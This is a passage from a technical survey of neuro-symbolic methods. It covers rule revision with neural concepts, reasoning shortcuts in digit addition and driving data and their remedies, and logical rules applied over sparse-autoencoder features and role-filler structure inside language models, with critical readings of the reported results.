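where α reflects how well earlier neural concepts turned out. It then compares this with *R*, the score of the best edit whose effect it can calculate exactly, and divides the difference by the uncertainty. In a small example by Bocklandt and colleagues, the original rule has an F1 score of 0.55. A neural concept could change this to anything between 0.50 and 0.86, while adding an ordinary condition is certain to give 0.77. With α = 0.5, the expected score for the neural concept is 0.68, so NeTheR adds the ordinary condition. With α = 0.8, the expected score is 0.79, and NeTheR inserts the network.

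To test NeTheR, Bocklandt and colleagues made 216 artificial rules for nine data sets, damaged them by removing conditions, and hid the removed attributes from the system. NeTheR's edits raised the average F1 score by 0.07 to 0.15 on every data set. In a harder test, the starting rules were decision trees learned from the data, which need not resemble the true rules. F1 then rose by 0.05 to 0.16 on the six image data sets but fell by 0.03 to 0.10 on the other three, which contained music and measurements over time.

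The neural concepts seem to be the weak point on non-image data. Over both tests, they lowered F1 there by an average of 0.07, although they had raised it by 0.14 on the validation examples used to choose the edits. Bocklandt and colleagues attribute this to training the non-image networks from scratch, whereas the image networks were pretrained. The size of the effect is unclear because their figures do not fully agree. In the first test, the contributions of the three kinds of edit on non-image data add up to a loss of 0.06, but the main results show gains of 0.07 to 0.08.

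These tests used the attributes listed in the data sets, so they don't show what happens when both the rules and the network's readings are in doubt, as in digit addition with a wrong rule. If a network regularly misread gills, for instance, NeTheR might change the rule to fit the misreading, which would override the network's error.

An inserted concept also has no fixed meaning. In the photograph example, it might learn to recognise wings, or open sky if that gave the right labels. The revised rule would then be more accurate, but a person reading it would find an unnamed condition.

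## Right answers from wrong concepts

A program that works back from a known answer can correct a misreading only if the misreading causes a contradiction. A wrong grounding never causes a contradiction if it satisfies every rule and gives the right answer on every training example. Researchers call such a grounding a reasoning shortcut. The symbolic layer cannot detect it because that layer receives only the concepts, which fit both the rules and the answer.

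### Three ways to read the same sums

Suppose a network reads images of the digits 0 to 4 one at a time, and a fixed rule adds two readings. The training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

The first sum forces the network to read images of 0 as 0, since no other digit gives 0 when added to itself. The second then forces it to read images of 1 as 1. But the other two sums leave a choice. The network can read images of 2 as 2, 3 or 4, and its readings of 3 and 4 follow by subtraction. (If it read a 2 as a 1, the 4 would have to be a 5, which is not among the digits.)

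| Images of 2, 3 and 4 read as | Answer to 2 + 3 | Answer to 2 + 4 | Answer to 3 + 4 (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three readings give the correct answer for every training sum, so the training sums give no basis for choosing the first. The other two give the wrong answer for the new sum 3 + 4.

Marconato and colleagues give a formal definition. Let *g* be the true concepts of an input, α(*g*) the concepts the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if

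β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data, but α(*g*) ≠ *g* for at least one *g*.

In Bembenek and Murray's terms, the network is output correct on all the training data but not symbol correct. The definition assumes that the rule and the training answers are correct, so checking them will not reveal the problem.

If the training data include sums for every pair of digits, only the intended reading is left. The double 2 + 2 = 4 forces the network to read a 2 as a 2, and the readings of 3 and 4 then follow from the original sums. Marconato and colleagues describe a general result of this kind for networks that read each image separately. It requires the rule to give a different answer for each digit when all the images show that digit. Addition meets this requirement, since the doubles are 0, 2, 4 and so on.

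Exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, fails the test because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. Bembenek and Murray use it as their extreme case. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 is output correct on every input and symbol correct on none, and more data of the same kind won't change that. Adding a third bit would, because the XOR of three 1s is 1 and the XOR of three 0s is 0.

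The result for addition also depends on the network reading the images separately. A network that looks at both images together can turn each pair of digits into any other pair with the same sum. If *M* pairs share a sum, there are *M^M* ways to do this. For the digits 0 to 4, the number of readings that fit every possible sum is

1 · 2² · 3³ · 4⁴ · 5⁵ · 4⁴ · 3³ · 2² · 1 ≈ 2.4 trillion,

and only one of them is right.

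Even when only the right reading fits all the data, training may not find it. Bembenek and Murray trained digit-addition networks on 30,000 sums, starting from 100 different sets of random weights. One training method used the correction closest to the network's own reading, and another used all possible corrections weighted by probability. The share of correct sums exceeded the share of correctly read pairs by at least 30 percentage points in 7 of 100 runs with the first method and 6 of 100 with the second. These networks read some digits too high and others too low by the same amount, so the errors cancelled in about half the sums. Checking the answers would have revealed the problem because the other half were wrong, but it would not reveal a complete shortcut, which gets every sum right.

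A third method, which picks corrections partly at random, had no such failures in that experiment. But it failed this way in 10 of 100 runs when the training data contained only doubles, even though the network could already read digits well. The method treated every pair of digits as possible and included no rule that the two digits always matched.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The best-known example uses BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with the actions a car may safely take. In a simplified version, the concepts are "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian", and the car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian will still stop when it should.

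*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analyses the causes of such shortcuts and possible remedies. Marconato and colleagues write that problems arise when someone reuses the network with another rule, such as one that lets an ambulance cross a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road.

| Scene | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Ambulance rule in an emergency |
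|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, no pedestrian | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (right) |
| Pedestrian, no red light | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |

The new rule is correct, and all the answers under the old rule were correct too. The error was in the network from the start, but it didn't affect the answers until a rule treated pedestrians and red lights differently.

More images would not have prevented this. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight possible combinations. If the car may go only when there is a green light and neither a red light nor a pedestrian, the other seven all mean "stop". A sufficiently flexible network can therefore report any of those seven in place of any other and still give the right answer, so there are 7⁷ = 823,543 ways of reading the concepts that fit every possible image.

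The full benchmark leaves even more room for right answers from wrong concepts. Its rules derive four actions from 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, according to *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026). That makes about a million combinations of concepts but at most 16 combinations of actions, so each answer follows from at least 65,000 combinations of concepts on average.

Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut may do no harm if people need only the answers and new inputs resemble the training data. But it matters to anyone who relies on the concepts. For example, the driving system would explain that it stopped for a red light when there was none. As in digit addition, a proof about pedestrians would cover only what the network classifies as a pedestrian. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) collects tasks for studying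 these failures, including BDD-OIA and a newer driving data set, SDD-OIA. The suite tests the concepts as well as the answers, because accuracy on the answers alone cannot show whether a network has learned a shortcut.

### Reading errors that do show

Ordinary misreadings are easier to notice. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, combined a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, with exact logical rules. To see how reading errors affect the answers, they flipped each of the test images' true concepts with probability *p* and applied the rules to the result.

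With *p* = 0, the concepts and the answers were both 100% correct. As *p* increased, the concepts became less accurate, which made the answers less accurate too. Answer accuracy could not fall below concept accuracy, because an image's concepts counted as correct only if every one was right, and the rules then always give the right answer. With a shortcut, unlike in this test, every answer can be right even when concept accuracy is zero.

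The number of misreadings that affect the answers depends on the rule. The next table gives the model's results without added noise, as percentages.

| Task | All concepts right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Add two three-digit numbers | 54.5 | 54.6 |
| XOR of seven handwritten bits | 48.8 | 60.3 |
| Do all objects of the same shape have the same colour? (seven objects) | 62.4 | 92.2 |

Almost every misread number led to a wrong sum. In the task with shapes and colours, the model misread something in 37.6% of the images but still gave the right answer for about four in five of those. If several objects break the rule, misreading one of them usually doesn't change the answer. Someone who checked only the answers would greatly overestimate how well the model reads such images, even though it was not trained to fit the answers and so its training did not encourage shortcuts.

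Xu found a similar effect in digit arithmetic. In 40,000 tests over ten training runs, networks trained only on the answers misread digits but still got the right answer 94 times. All 94 cases were multiplication problems with the answer 0, probably because when one digit is 0, the network can misread the other as anything and still get 0. To get 12 from a misread 3 × 4, it has to misread both digits in a way that compensates, for instance as 2 × 6. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors occurred in problems where 7 had this effect.

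Most of these errors, all of which Xu calls shortcuts, may be ordinary misreadings that the rule cannot expose. Xu calculated that 6.2 would occur per training run if each network made its usual errors on the two digits independently, compared with 9.4 observed. Chance misreadings could therefore account for about two-thirds of the errors, and something about training must explain the rest.

### Shortcuts that differ only in their labels

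Xu mainly tries to work out which shortcuts are the same failure under different names. In the XOR task, for example, a network that swaps 0 and 1 still tells the two digits apart perfectly and only gets their names wrong. Xu calls a relabelling a value symmetry if it turns every set of concept values that satisfies the rule into another that satisfies it.

An earlier method by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino applied one relabelling to all concepts at once, which is awkward when the concepts have different kinds of values. In one benchmark, two objects must have the same colour, shape and material, and the settings allow two colours, three shapes and two materials. Applying the method requires forcing these into a common list of values. Xu did this in the most direct way, by numbering the values and padding the shorter lists. The method then found no symmetry connecting 90.9% of pairs of valid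 solutions. The order of the shapes in a settings file determined which shape the method treated as special.

Xu's version gives each concept its own relabelling. Applied to the same rule, it shows that symmetries connect all 12 valid solutions. Xu then trained 20 models on this rule, using artificial inputs instead of pictures. The models made 20,223 errors that left the answer unchanged, and all of them fitted the prediction. The padded method would have classed 78–88% of these errors as unexplained.

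If a network has only mixed up the labels, a person can look at what it has learned and rename the concepts. Renaming does not work when the network has merged two concepts. In the second reading of the five-digit example, images of 2 and 4 both become 3, so renaming cannot tell them apart. Value symmetries also do not cover the driving case, because confusing pedestrians with red lights exchanges one concept for another, while a value symmetry only changes the values within each concept.

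### Ruling out the wrong readings

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts during training. In the five-digit example, labelled images of 2 would be enough, because the other readings follow from the sums. A more flexible network may need labels for many more cases. Marconato and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, someone would have to label every combination of concepts, since the network could read the labelled combinations correctly and still misread the others. Another model could supply the labels with less human effort, but its mistakes would enter the training data.

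Chen and colleagues show how much concept labels can help. They trained their vision-language model to name the concepts in images with few objects, then tested it on images with more. With this training, the share of seven-object images in which it read every shape and colour correctly rose from 62.4% to 85.8%. For five handwritten bits, the share rose from 64.5% to 88.4%, and adding the rules gave the right XOR in 90.5% of cases. The same model trained directly on the answers, without rules, got 99.8% right with three bits but only 46.6% with five, which is no better than guessing. Concept labels helped little with pairs of seven-digit numbers, where they raised reading accuracy from 52.1% to 53.1%.

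An option that requires less labelling is to give the network a few examples of each concept. The network averages the encodings of these examples to form a prototype, then assigns each new image the concept with the nearest prototype. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tested this on handwritten digits and coloured shapes, with one labelled image per concept class. It reports that prototypes reduced shortcuts in these tests and on BDD-OIA. The method assumes that images of the same concept have similar encodings, which is more plausible for digits than for the varied things that can block a road.

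Training on several tasks at once can also rule out wrong readings. In the five-digit example, recording which digit in each pair is larger would be enough, because both wrong readings make the 2 larger than the 3. But the choice of tasks matters. Marconato and colleagues give an example with only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Recording which digit is larger is not enough there, because a network could still read 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1.

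They recommend adding the product of the digits instead, and state that only the intended reading then fits. This is not quite right for those two examples alone. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the digits. More pairs would rule out this swap. In the five-digit example, 2 appears with both 3 and 4, and adding the products leaves only the intended reading.

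Another option is to add rules. For driving, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, the network can then no longer report the pedestrian as a red light. This helps only if the training data contain such scenes, and a flexible network could still confuse pedestrians with red lights whenever no green light is visible. Some tasks also have no sensible rule to add. The rules of addition, for example, are already complete, and changing them would make the answers wrong.

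Other remedies limit what the network can learn. Processing each object separately rules out most of the 2.4 trillion readings in the earlier calculation, and if the training data includes all the sums, only the right reading remains. In a street scene, though, another program first has to find the objects, and it may make mistakes.

Another option is to require the network to redraw the image from its concepts. This would rule out both wrong readings in the five-digit example, since each merges two digits. The first reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and the second reads both 1 and 3 as 1. It would not rule out swapping 0 and 1 in the XOR task, because the network can redraw the images just as well with the names swapped. Redrawing a whole street from a list of concepts is also far harder than redrawing a digit.

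Marconato and colleagues summarise which remedies removed every shortcut in published tests.

| Remedy | What it requires | Arithmetic | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Labels, possibly for many combinations | All removed | Some remained |
| Prototypes | A few labelled examples per concept | All removed | Some remained |
| Several tasks | Answers for each task | All removed | Not tested |
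| Corrections worked back from the answer | No extra labels | All removed | Some remained |
| Redrawing the input | An extra network | All removed | Not tested |
| Spreading predictions evenly over concepts | No extra labels | Not tested | Some remained |

None of the remedies tested on BDD-OIA removed every shortcut, even those that used concept labels. Success in arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that a remedy will work on tasks with many concepts and few answers. Combining remedies may help, but some conflict with each other. For instance, one method discourages the network from being certain about any concept, while concept labels train it to be certain.

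Researchers can check for some shortcuts before training. A tool in the 2024 benchmark suite turns the task into a logical formula whose solutions are the readings that fit, then estimates their number. For the five-digit example, the count would be three. The tool assumes that the network reads each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. A newer procedure by Takemura and colleagues checks whether the intended reading is the only one that fits. Both can show that a task is risky, but not which reading a particular network has learned.

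### Making the network doubt the right concepts

When no practical remedy removes all the shortcuts, the network can at least indicate which concepts are doubtful. However, Marconato and colleagues report that networks trained in the ordinary way tend to assign very high confidence even to concepts they have learned wrongly.

BEARS trains several networks to give the right answers while reading the images differently from one another. Five to ten networks are usually enough. In the five-digit example, three networks, one for each possible reading, would agree on images of 0 and 1 but would label an image of 2 as 2, 3 and 4. A person could then see that the training data wasn't enough to determine which images show a 2.

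The system has to keep each network's readings together. For the images of 2 and 3, the three networks output 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 4 and 1, and each pair adds up to 5. If the system averaged the readings for each image separately, it would give 2, 3 and 4 a probability of one-third each for the first image, and 1, 2 and 3 a probability of one-third each for the second. Only three of the nine possible pairs add up to 5, so the right answer would have a probability of one-third. Many systems treat concepts as independent in this way to save computation. Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that, for most rules, such systems cannot represent the right kind of uncertainty about the concepts while still giving the right answers.

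A more recent method, NeSyDM, needs only one network. It starts with all concepts blank and fills them in over several steps, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. In experiments, its uncertainty matched its actual errors at least as well as that of bears did, and it identified concepts in unfamiliar data at least as accurately.

Expressing doubt shows where a correction is needed, but does not make the correction. Training needs fewer labels if a person labels the concepts the networks disagree about most.

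### Using a model that already knows the concepts

All these remedies still have a network learn concepts from the answers they lead to, which causes the problem. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) propose dropping this approach. They prompt a foundation model, a large model trained on broad, general data, to identify the concepts, and an ordinary program then applies the rules. Since the rules play no part in training the model, training does not reward it for adjusting the concepts to fit the rules.

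They compared this with networks trained through the rules. The second column of the table gives the accuracy of the best trained system minus that of the best prompted one. The last column shows how often the trained system's concepts were right on questions that only it had answered correctly.

| Task | Advantage of training (percentage points) | Concepts right when only the trained system had the right answer (%) |
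|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | +11 | Not measured |
| Handwritten formulas | +25 | Not measured |
| Family relationships in a text | −39 | 0 |
| Identifying plants from leaves | +31 | 16 |
| Questions about computer-generated scenes | −15 | 14 |

In the three tasks where researchers checked this, the trained systems' extra right answers mostly came from wrong concepts. In the leaf task, the trained network's large advantage in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognizes the leaves' features. Most people who looked at the photographs rejected its description of the leaf's edge and shape. They hardly agreed about texture, so the photographs may not show enough to settle it.

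Not all of these cases are reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because some of the rules were incomplete. In one question about a family, the prompted model extracted the right facts, but the program could not derive the answer from them. The trained system reached the right answer by adding a false fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son. The network had learned to compensate for a faulty rule, so better concept labels would have made its answer wrong.

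Slight noise in the images also hurt the trained networks more, lowering their accuracy by 21 points in one test and 11 in another, compared with 6 points in each for the prompted models. The prompted models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which much stronger models have since replaced, so where training had the advantage, the gap may now be smaller.

A prompted model can still misread images, and it may misread most of the difficult ones. Chen and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on SDD-OIA, where each image has 21 yes-or-no concepts. The model did not get all 21 right on any test image. After training on concept labels, it got all 21 right on 37.3% of test images, and on 31.9% of images with combinations of actions held out from training. If errors on different concepts were independent, 37.3% would correspond to about 95% accuracy on each concept.

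## Logical rules over the internal features of a language model

Stein and colleagues prompted a foundation model to name the concepts in an input, then ran rules on its answers. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) instead reads the concepts from a language model's activations, before the model has written anything. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features. A program applies logical rules to the concepts it finds among these features, then pushes the model's activations towards the conclusion.

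### From features to propositions

Helff and colleagues used two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with an existing sparse autoencoder attached to one of its later layers. They first built a dictionary of concepts. Each entry has a name, a way of computing a score from the features, and a threshold. The score can come from

- a single feature,
- a weighted group of features, if each covers only part of the concept, or
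- a small decision tree, which can express conditions such as "slurs, but not in an educational text".

The program finds the features for "red" using text in which the relevant words are labelled. For each feature, it takes the average activation on words labelled "red" and subtracts the average on all other words. It then keeps the features with the largest differences. It learns the decision trees from the same kind of labels. The threshold τ is the value with the best balanced accuracy on these labels.

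When the model reads a new text, the strength of concept *c* at word *t* is

*A*(*c*, *t*) = max(score(*c*, *t*) − τ*_c*, 0)

If "bridge" scores 2.4 and its threshold is 1.5, the program treats "bridge" as true, with a strength of 0.9. The program can also average the scores over a whole passage, which suits concepts, such as sarcasm, that no single word expresses.

Suppose the dictionary has no entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. A user can add the rule

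bridge and San Francisco and USA → Golden Gate Bridge

If a sentence activates all three concepts, the program adds "Golden Gate Bridge" to the list of true propositions. This rule is only approximate, since a sentence about San Francisco's Bay Bridge would lead to the same conclusion. The program keeps applying rules until nothing new follows, like the burglar-alarm program described earlier.

The last step is steering, which adds the direction of the inferred concept to the model's activation vector *h*:

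*h*′ = *h* + α · ‖*h*‖ · (*D* × *w*) / ‖*D*‖

Here *D* contains the directions that the autoencoder uses for the concept's features, and *w* contains their weights. For a concept with one feature and α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as *h*. A negative α suppresses the concept.

### Invented animals and painted trains

The deduction test, PrOntoQA, uses invented words. In one problem, Alex is a lempus, and the model has to say whether "Alex is not fast" is true. This takes five steps: every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. The problem also contains 19 irrelevant statements.

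Helff and colleagues also made a set of colour puzzles. Each describes a train with three cars painted in the colours of a flag, and the model has to name the country. In a harder version, similes replace some of the colours, so that a red car is "painted like a tomato". A third test, ProverQA, consists of short stories with facts and rules, each followed by a statement that is true, false or uncertain.

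The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second column is for the chat version of Llama, which writes out its reasoning four times and gives its most common answer.

| Task | Llama alone | Chat Llama, four attempts | Llama with rules | Gemma with rules | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, one step | 51.0 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| Deduction, five steps | 50.3 | 70.5 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
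| Trains, colours named | 41.0 | 91.3 | 74.7 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Trains, similes | 29.7 | 83.7 | 62.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| Stories, hardest level | 36.8 | 43.4 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

With the rules, Llama was as accurate on five steps as on one, while GPT-4o and the chat version of Llama got much worse.

### What the rules corrected

The experimental set-up largely explains this. When Llama was tested by itself, it received the statements about Alex and the invented animals as text. In the combined system, the logic program received them as ready-made rules and the model received only the question, so the program did all the deduction. The model's features only had to show what the question mentioned, and steering then pushed the model towards the program's answer. Helff and colleagues chose the directions for "True" and "False" by hand. For Gemma on the stories, they set α to 10, so by the formula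 the added vector was ten times as long as the model's activation vector.

A program that searched the question for "Alex" and "fast" and applied the same rules would presumably get every answer right, so the combined system's 5% error rate on deduction comes from going through the network. Hu and colleagues' Sudoku system lost accuracy in a similar way when the puzzles came as numbers.

Helff and colleagues checked whether the form of the rules mattered. They gave the chat version of Llama the same structured rules as text, and it scored 50.6% on five-step problems, no better than guessing. Access to the rules therefore doesn't explain the difference. But the model had to do the deduction itself, while the combined system left that to the program.

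The correction overrides Llama without changing its weights, so Llama would go back to 50.3% without the program. Every new problem also needs its own set of rules. In contrast, *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and other models by training them on ProverQA with rewards for proof steps that a solver has verified.

The program also doesn't look for errors. It never compares its conclusion with the answer the model would have given, so it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. With the colours named, Llama alone identified Romania's train in none of 20 puzzles and Spain's in all 20. With the rules, it identified Romania's every time but Spain's only 35% of the time. Llama may have got some of the replaced answers right by luck, though. On its own, it got several countries right every time and several others never,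 which suggests that it often gave the same few answers whatever the colours were.

Separating the steps makes errors easier to locate. The system detected every named colour correctly in both models, but Llama gave the right country only 74.7% of the time. The link from a sequence of colours to a country is exact, so most of the errors probably came from steering.

The similes are the best reason to read concepts from activations, since a word search for "red" would miss a comparison to a tomato. The features originally matched to the colours detected none of the similes. Weighted groups of features with thresholds detected 93% of them in Llama and 91% in Gemma, although Gemma's groups detected yellow in "like a banana" only 12% of the time.

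Steering accuracy also depends heavily on α. On five-step deduction with Gemma, accuracy was 93.7% with α = 0.4, but only 75.0% with 0.3 and 77.0% with 0.5. With 0.2 or 0.6, it fell to about 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Helff and colleagues describe performance as stable across a broad range of settings, but these figures don't support that. They used a separate validation set to choose the settings for the train puzzles, but don't describe one for the deduction task.

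The comparison with unaided models is weak evidence that the method can debug a language model, because most of those models answered without written reasoning. When the chat version of Llama reasoned in writing and voted over four attempts, it did much better on the train puzzles than Llama with rules. But it used about 11 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 2,000 for Llama with rules, and it still did far worse on long deductions and hard stories.

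The unaided models also date from 2024 and early 2025. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), PrOntoQA is now highly saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models well. The benchmark requires only one kind of inference, from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". The results show that an external logic program can make up for a weak model's poor deduction, but they do not show that it would find or correct a current model's errors.

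### Recognising unsafe text

Helff and colleagues also tested whether the system could recognise unsafe text, using Llama and about 3,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled with 14 kinds of harm. This test did not measure whether steering made the model's answers safer. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

| How the system recognises a concept | All categories | Terrorism | Misinformation |
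|---|---|---|---|
| Most active feature, used directly | 57.9 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| Single feature | 73.4 | 52.2 | 51.2 |
| Weighted group of five features | 79.2 | 72.4 | 51.1 |
| Decision tree | 83.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 |

These gains came mostly from better detection of the categories, as the system moved from single features to decision trees trained on labelled examples. The logic contributed very little, because each rule has a single step, such as "terrorism → unsafe".

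Misinformation was the hardest category. Helff and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder has no features closely aligned with it. This is understandable because a false statement can use the same words as a true one, so recognising it requires knowing the facts.

### Features that seem to represent reasoning

Rules about a model's thinking would need even more abstract concepts. For instance, a rule might flag an answer if the model's "reasoning" feature was inactive. Several studies have claimed to find such features by comparing activations on worked reasoning with activations on ordinary text. Helff and colleagues used a similar comparison to find features for their dictionary.

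Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why this may find the wrong thing. Worked reasoning often contains the same few words, such as "wait", while the reasoning itself varies from text to text. They model an activation vector as

*h* = *a* · *v*₁ + *b* · *g*

where *v*₁ is the direction of the recurring cue and *g* is random variation spread over *k* − 1 other directions. In this simplified model, the autoencoder's penalty on active features, λ, shrinks each component by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that.

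Suppose *a* = *b* = 1, the variation is spread over 100 directions, and λ = 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The variation's components are typically about 0.1, so most shrink to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, on average, at most about 5% of the variation's energy (the sum of its squared components) remains, compared with 64% of the cue's. The feature that best separates reasoning from other text may therefore be one that detects "wait".

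They tested this on six open models. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning data, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This should have little effect on a feature that represents reasoning, but it significantly increased the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination.

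That range includes effects that Ma and colleagues classify as small. In the 14 combinations covered by their main results, 23–66% of the features showed a large effect. They also tried several ways of inserting words and counted only the strongest effect, which makes a feature more likely to look dependent on words.

They then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detected and tried to prove that the feature did not detect reasoning. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature stopped activating. Gemini also made the final judgement, and classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

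This is a demanding test, because a feature fails if a determined search finds exceptions. Applying it to features for simple concepts such as colours would show how many pass. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to individual features, since reasoning might be spread over many. Still, the right phrase could satisfy a rule that relied on one of the features they tested.

Strengthening the features didn't improve reasoning either. In a small test on Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues strengthened the three top-ranked features one at a time. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two of them and stayed the same for the third. On difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They tried only one strength, so the edits may have been too strong.

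These results are consistent with the problems with misleading feature labels described earlier. Those problems matter less for the train puzzles, where the system needs to detect words such as "red" and "tomato".

### Recording which word fills which position

A list of active concepts also leaves out how they are arranged. As printed, the rules for France and the Netherlands both require red, white and blue, so the system must also use the order of the cars. Similarly, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so a network that represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word would give both sentences the same representation.

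McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve this by pairing each item, called a filler, with its position, called a role. They approximate a network's representation with the formula

*W*(Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*

where *fᵢ* is the vector of a filler and *rᵢ* the vector of its role. The operation ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, giving a table, and *W* and *b* turn the sum of these tables into a vector.

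For example, let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" (1, 3), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and leave out the verb. With cats as the subject and dogs as the object, the sum is a table with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). If the two words swap roles, the rows become (1, 2) and (3, 1). Adding only the word vectors would give (3, 4) in both cases.

McCoy and colleagues choose the fillers and roles, then train the formula to match the network's activation vectors. To test it, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and let the network continue. In small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, the formula worked almost perfectly if a letter's role was its position counted from both ends, but poorly if every letter had the same role.

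Their main experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced the vectors for the problem itself at all 25 layers, but not those for the instructions and worked examples. The best version of the formula gave each word a role specific to the task and assumed that the word's vector also contained information about all earlier words. Average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original model's on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

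The formula describes what the vectors contain, not how the network produces them or works out the answer. The test also counts correct answers rather than how often the two versions agree, so it doesn't measure fidelity. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right, and a similar score with the formula doesn't show that both versions got the same syllogisms wrong, which someone tracing the cause of an error would need to know.

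### Editing a sentence inside the model

Because the formula is a sum, one can subtract the part for one filler and add the part for another:

*h*′ = *h* − *W*(*f*_old ⊗ *r*) + *W*(*f*_new ⊗ *r*)

In one example, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS the expression −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. They then changed the 3 to an 8 inside the model, which made the intended answer −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. The researchers also changed the roles of words, for instance by moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, which worked in 98.0% of cases. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials each, the average success rate was 90.3%.

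Such an edit has to change many vectors, because later words also carry information about earlier ones. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word in question, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over the sentence, which could cause problems for rules that look for a concept at a single word.

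They also checked whether the edits depend on grammar or just on word order. They compared pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two places in the word order, such as from fifth to eighth, but between different grammatical positions. If only word order mattered, each edit should also work on the other's sentence. In five of eight comparisons, the mismatched edits worked at most 7% of the time. In the other three, all involving relative clauses such as "who the professor stops", one or both of the mismatched edits worked in 38–61% of cases. The matching edits did much better even in those three, so grammar matters, but word order may account for part of the effect.

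A further test left certain filler-role pairs, such as a particular noun in a particular position, out of the formula's training. The formula handled these new pairs well in five of the six tasks, which suggests that the model combines fillers and roles systematically. The exception was arithmetic, where the formula led to the right answer on only 43% of validation problems with two new pairs, compared with 94–100% for the other tasks.

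Each of these edits made the model respond as if the prompt had been different, which a user could achieve more easily by changing the prompt. None of them corrected a mistake by the model. The method is also hard to apply widely, since researchers have to specify the roles for each task, and the experiments on this one model took more than 3,000 GPU hours.

One result suggests that the formula might be useful for correction. McCoy and colleagues trained separate networks to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model produces for the sentence's final full stop. For complex sentences and a middle layer of GPT-OSS, the networks reconstructed the sentence exactly 71% of the time from the model's own vectors and 96% of the time from the formula's. They infer that the model's vectors follow the symbolic structure imperfectly and that the formula removes the noise. But removing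 the noise did not make GPT-OSS noticeably better at the six tasks. A more direct test would be to take syllogisms that the model gets wrong, check whether its vectors assign a word to the wrong role, and see whether correcting the role also corrects the answer.

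## Solvers that check what a language model writes

ActivationReasoning needs access to a model's activations. Other systems apply logic to the text that a model writes, so they work even with models that people can use only through a chat window. A language model translates the text into formulas, and a solver tests them. If the test fails, the language model receives the solver's message and tries again.

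### One answer, checked twice

Suppose a shop has this policy: "Customers may return an item within 30 days of delivery, but may return a sale item only if it is faulty." A language model translates it into a formula:

return allowed ↔ (days ≤ 30) ∧ (¬sale ∨ faulty)

Here ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

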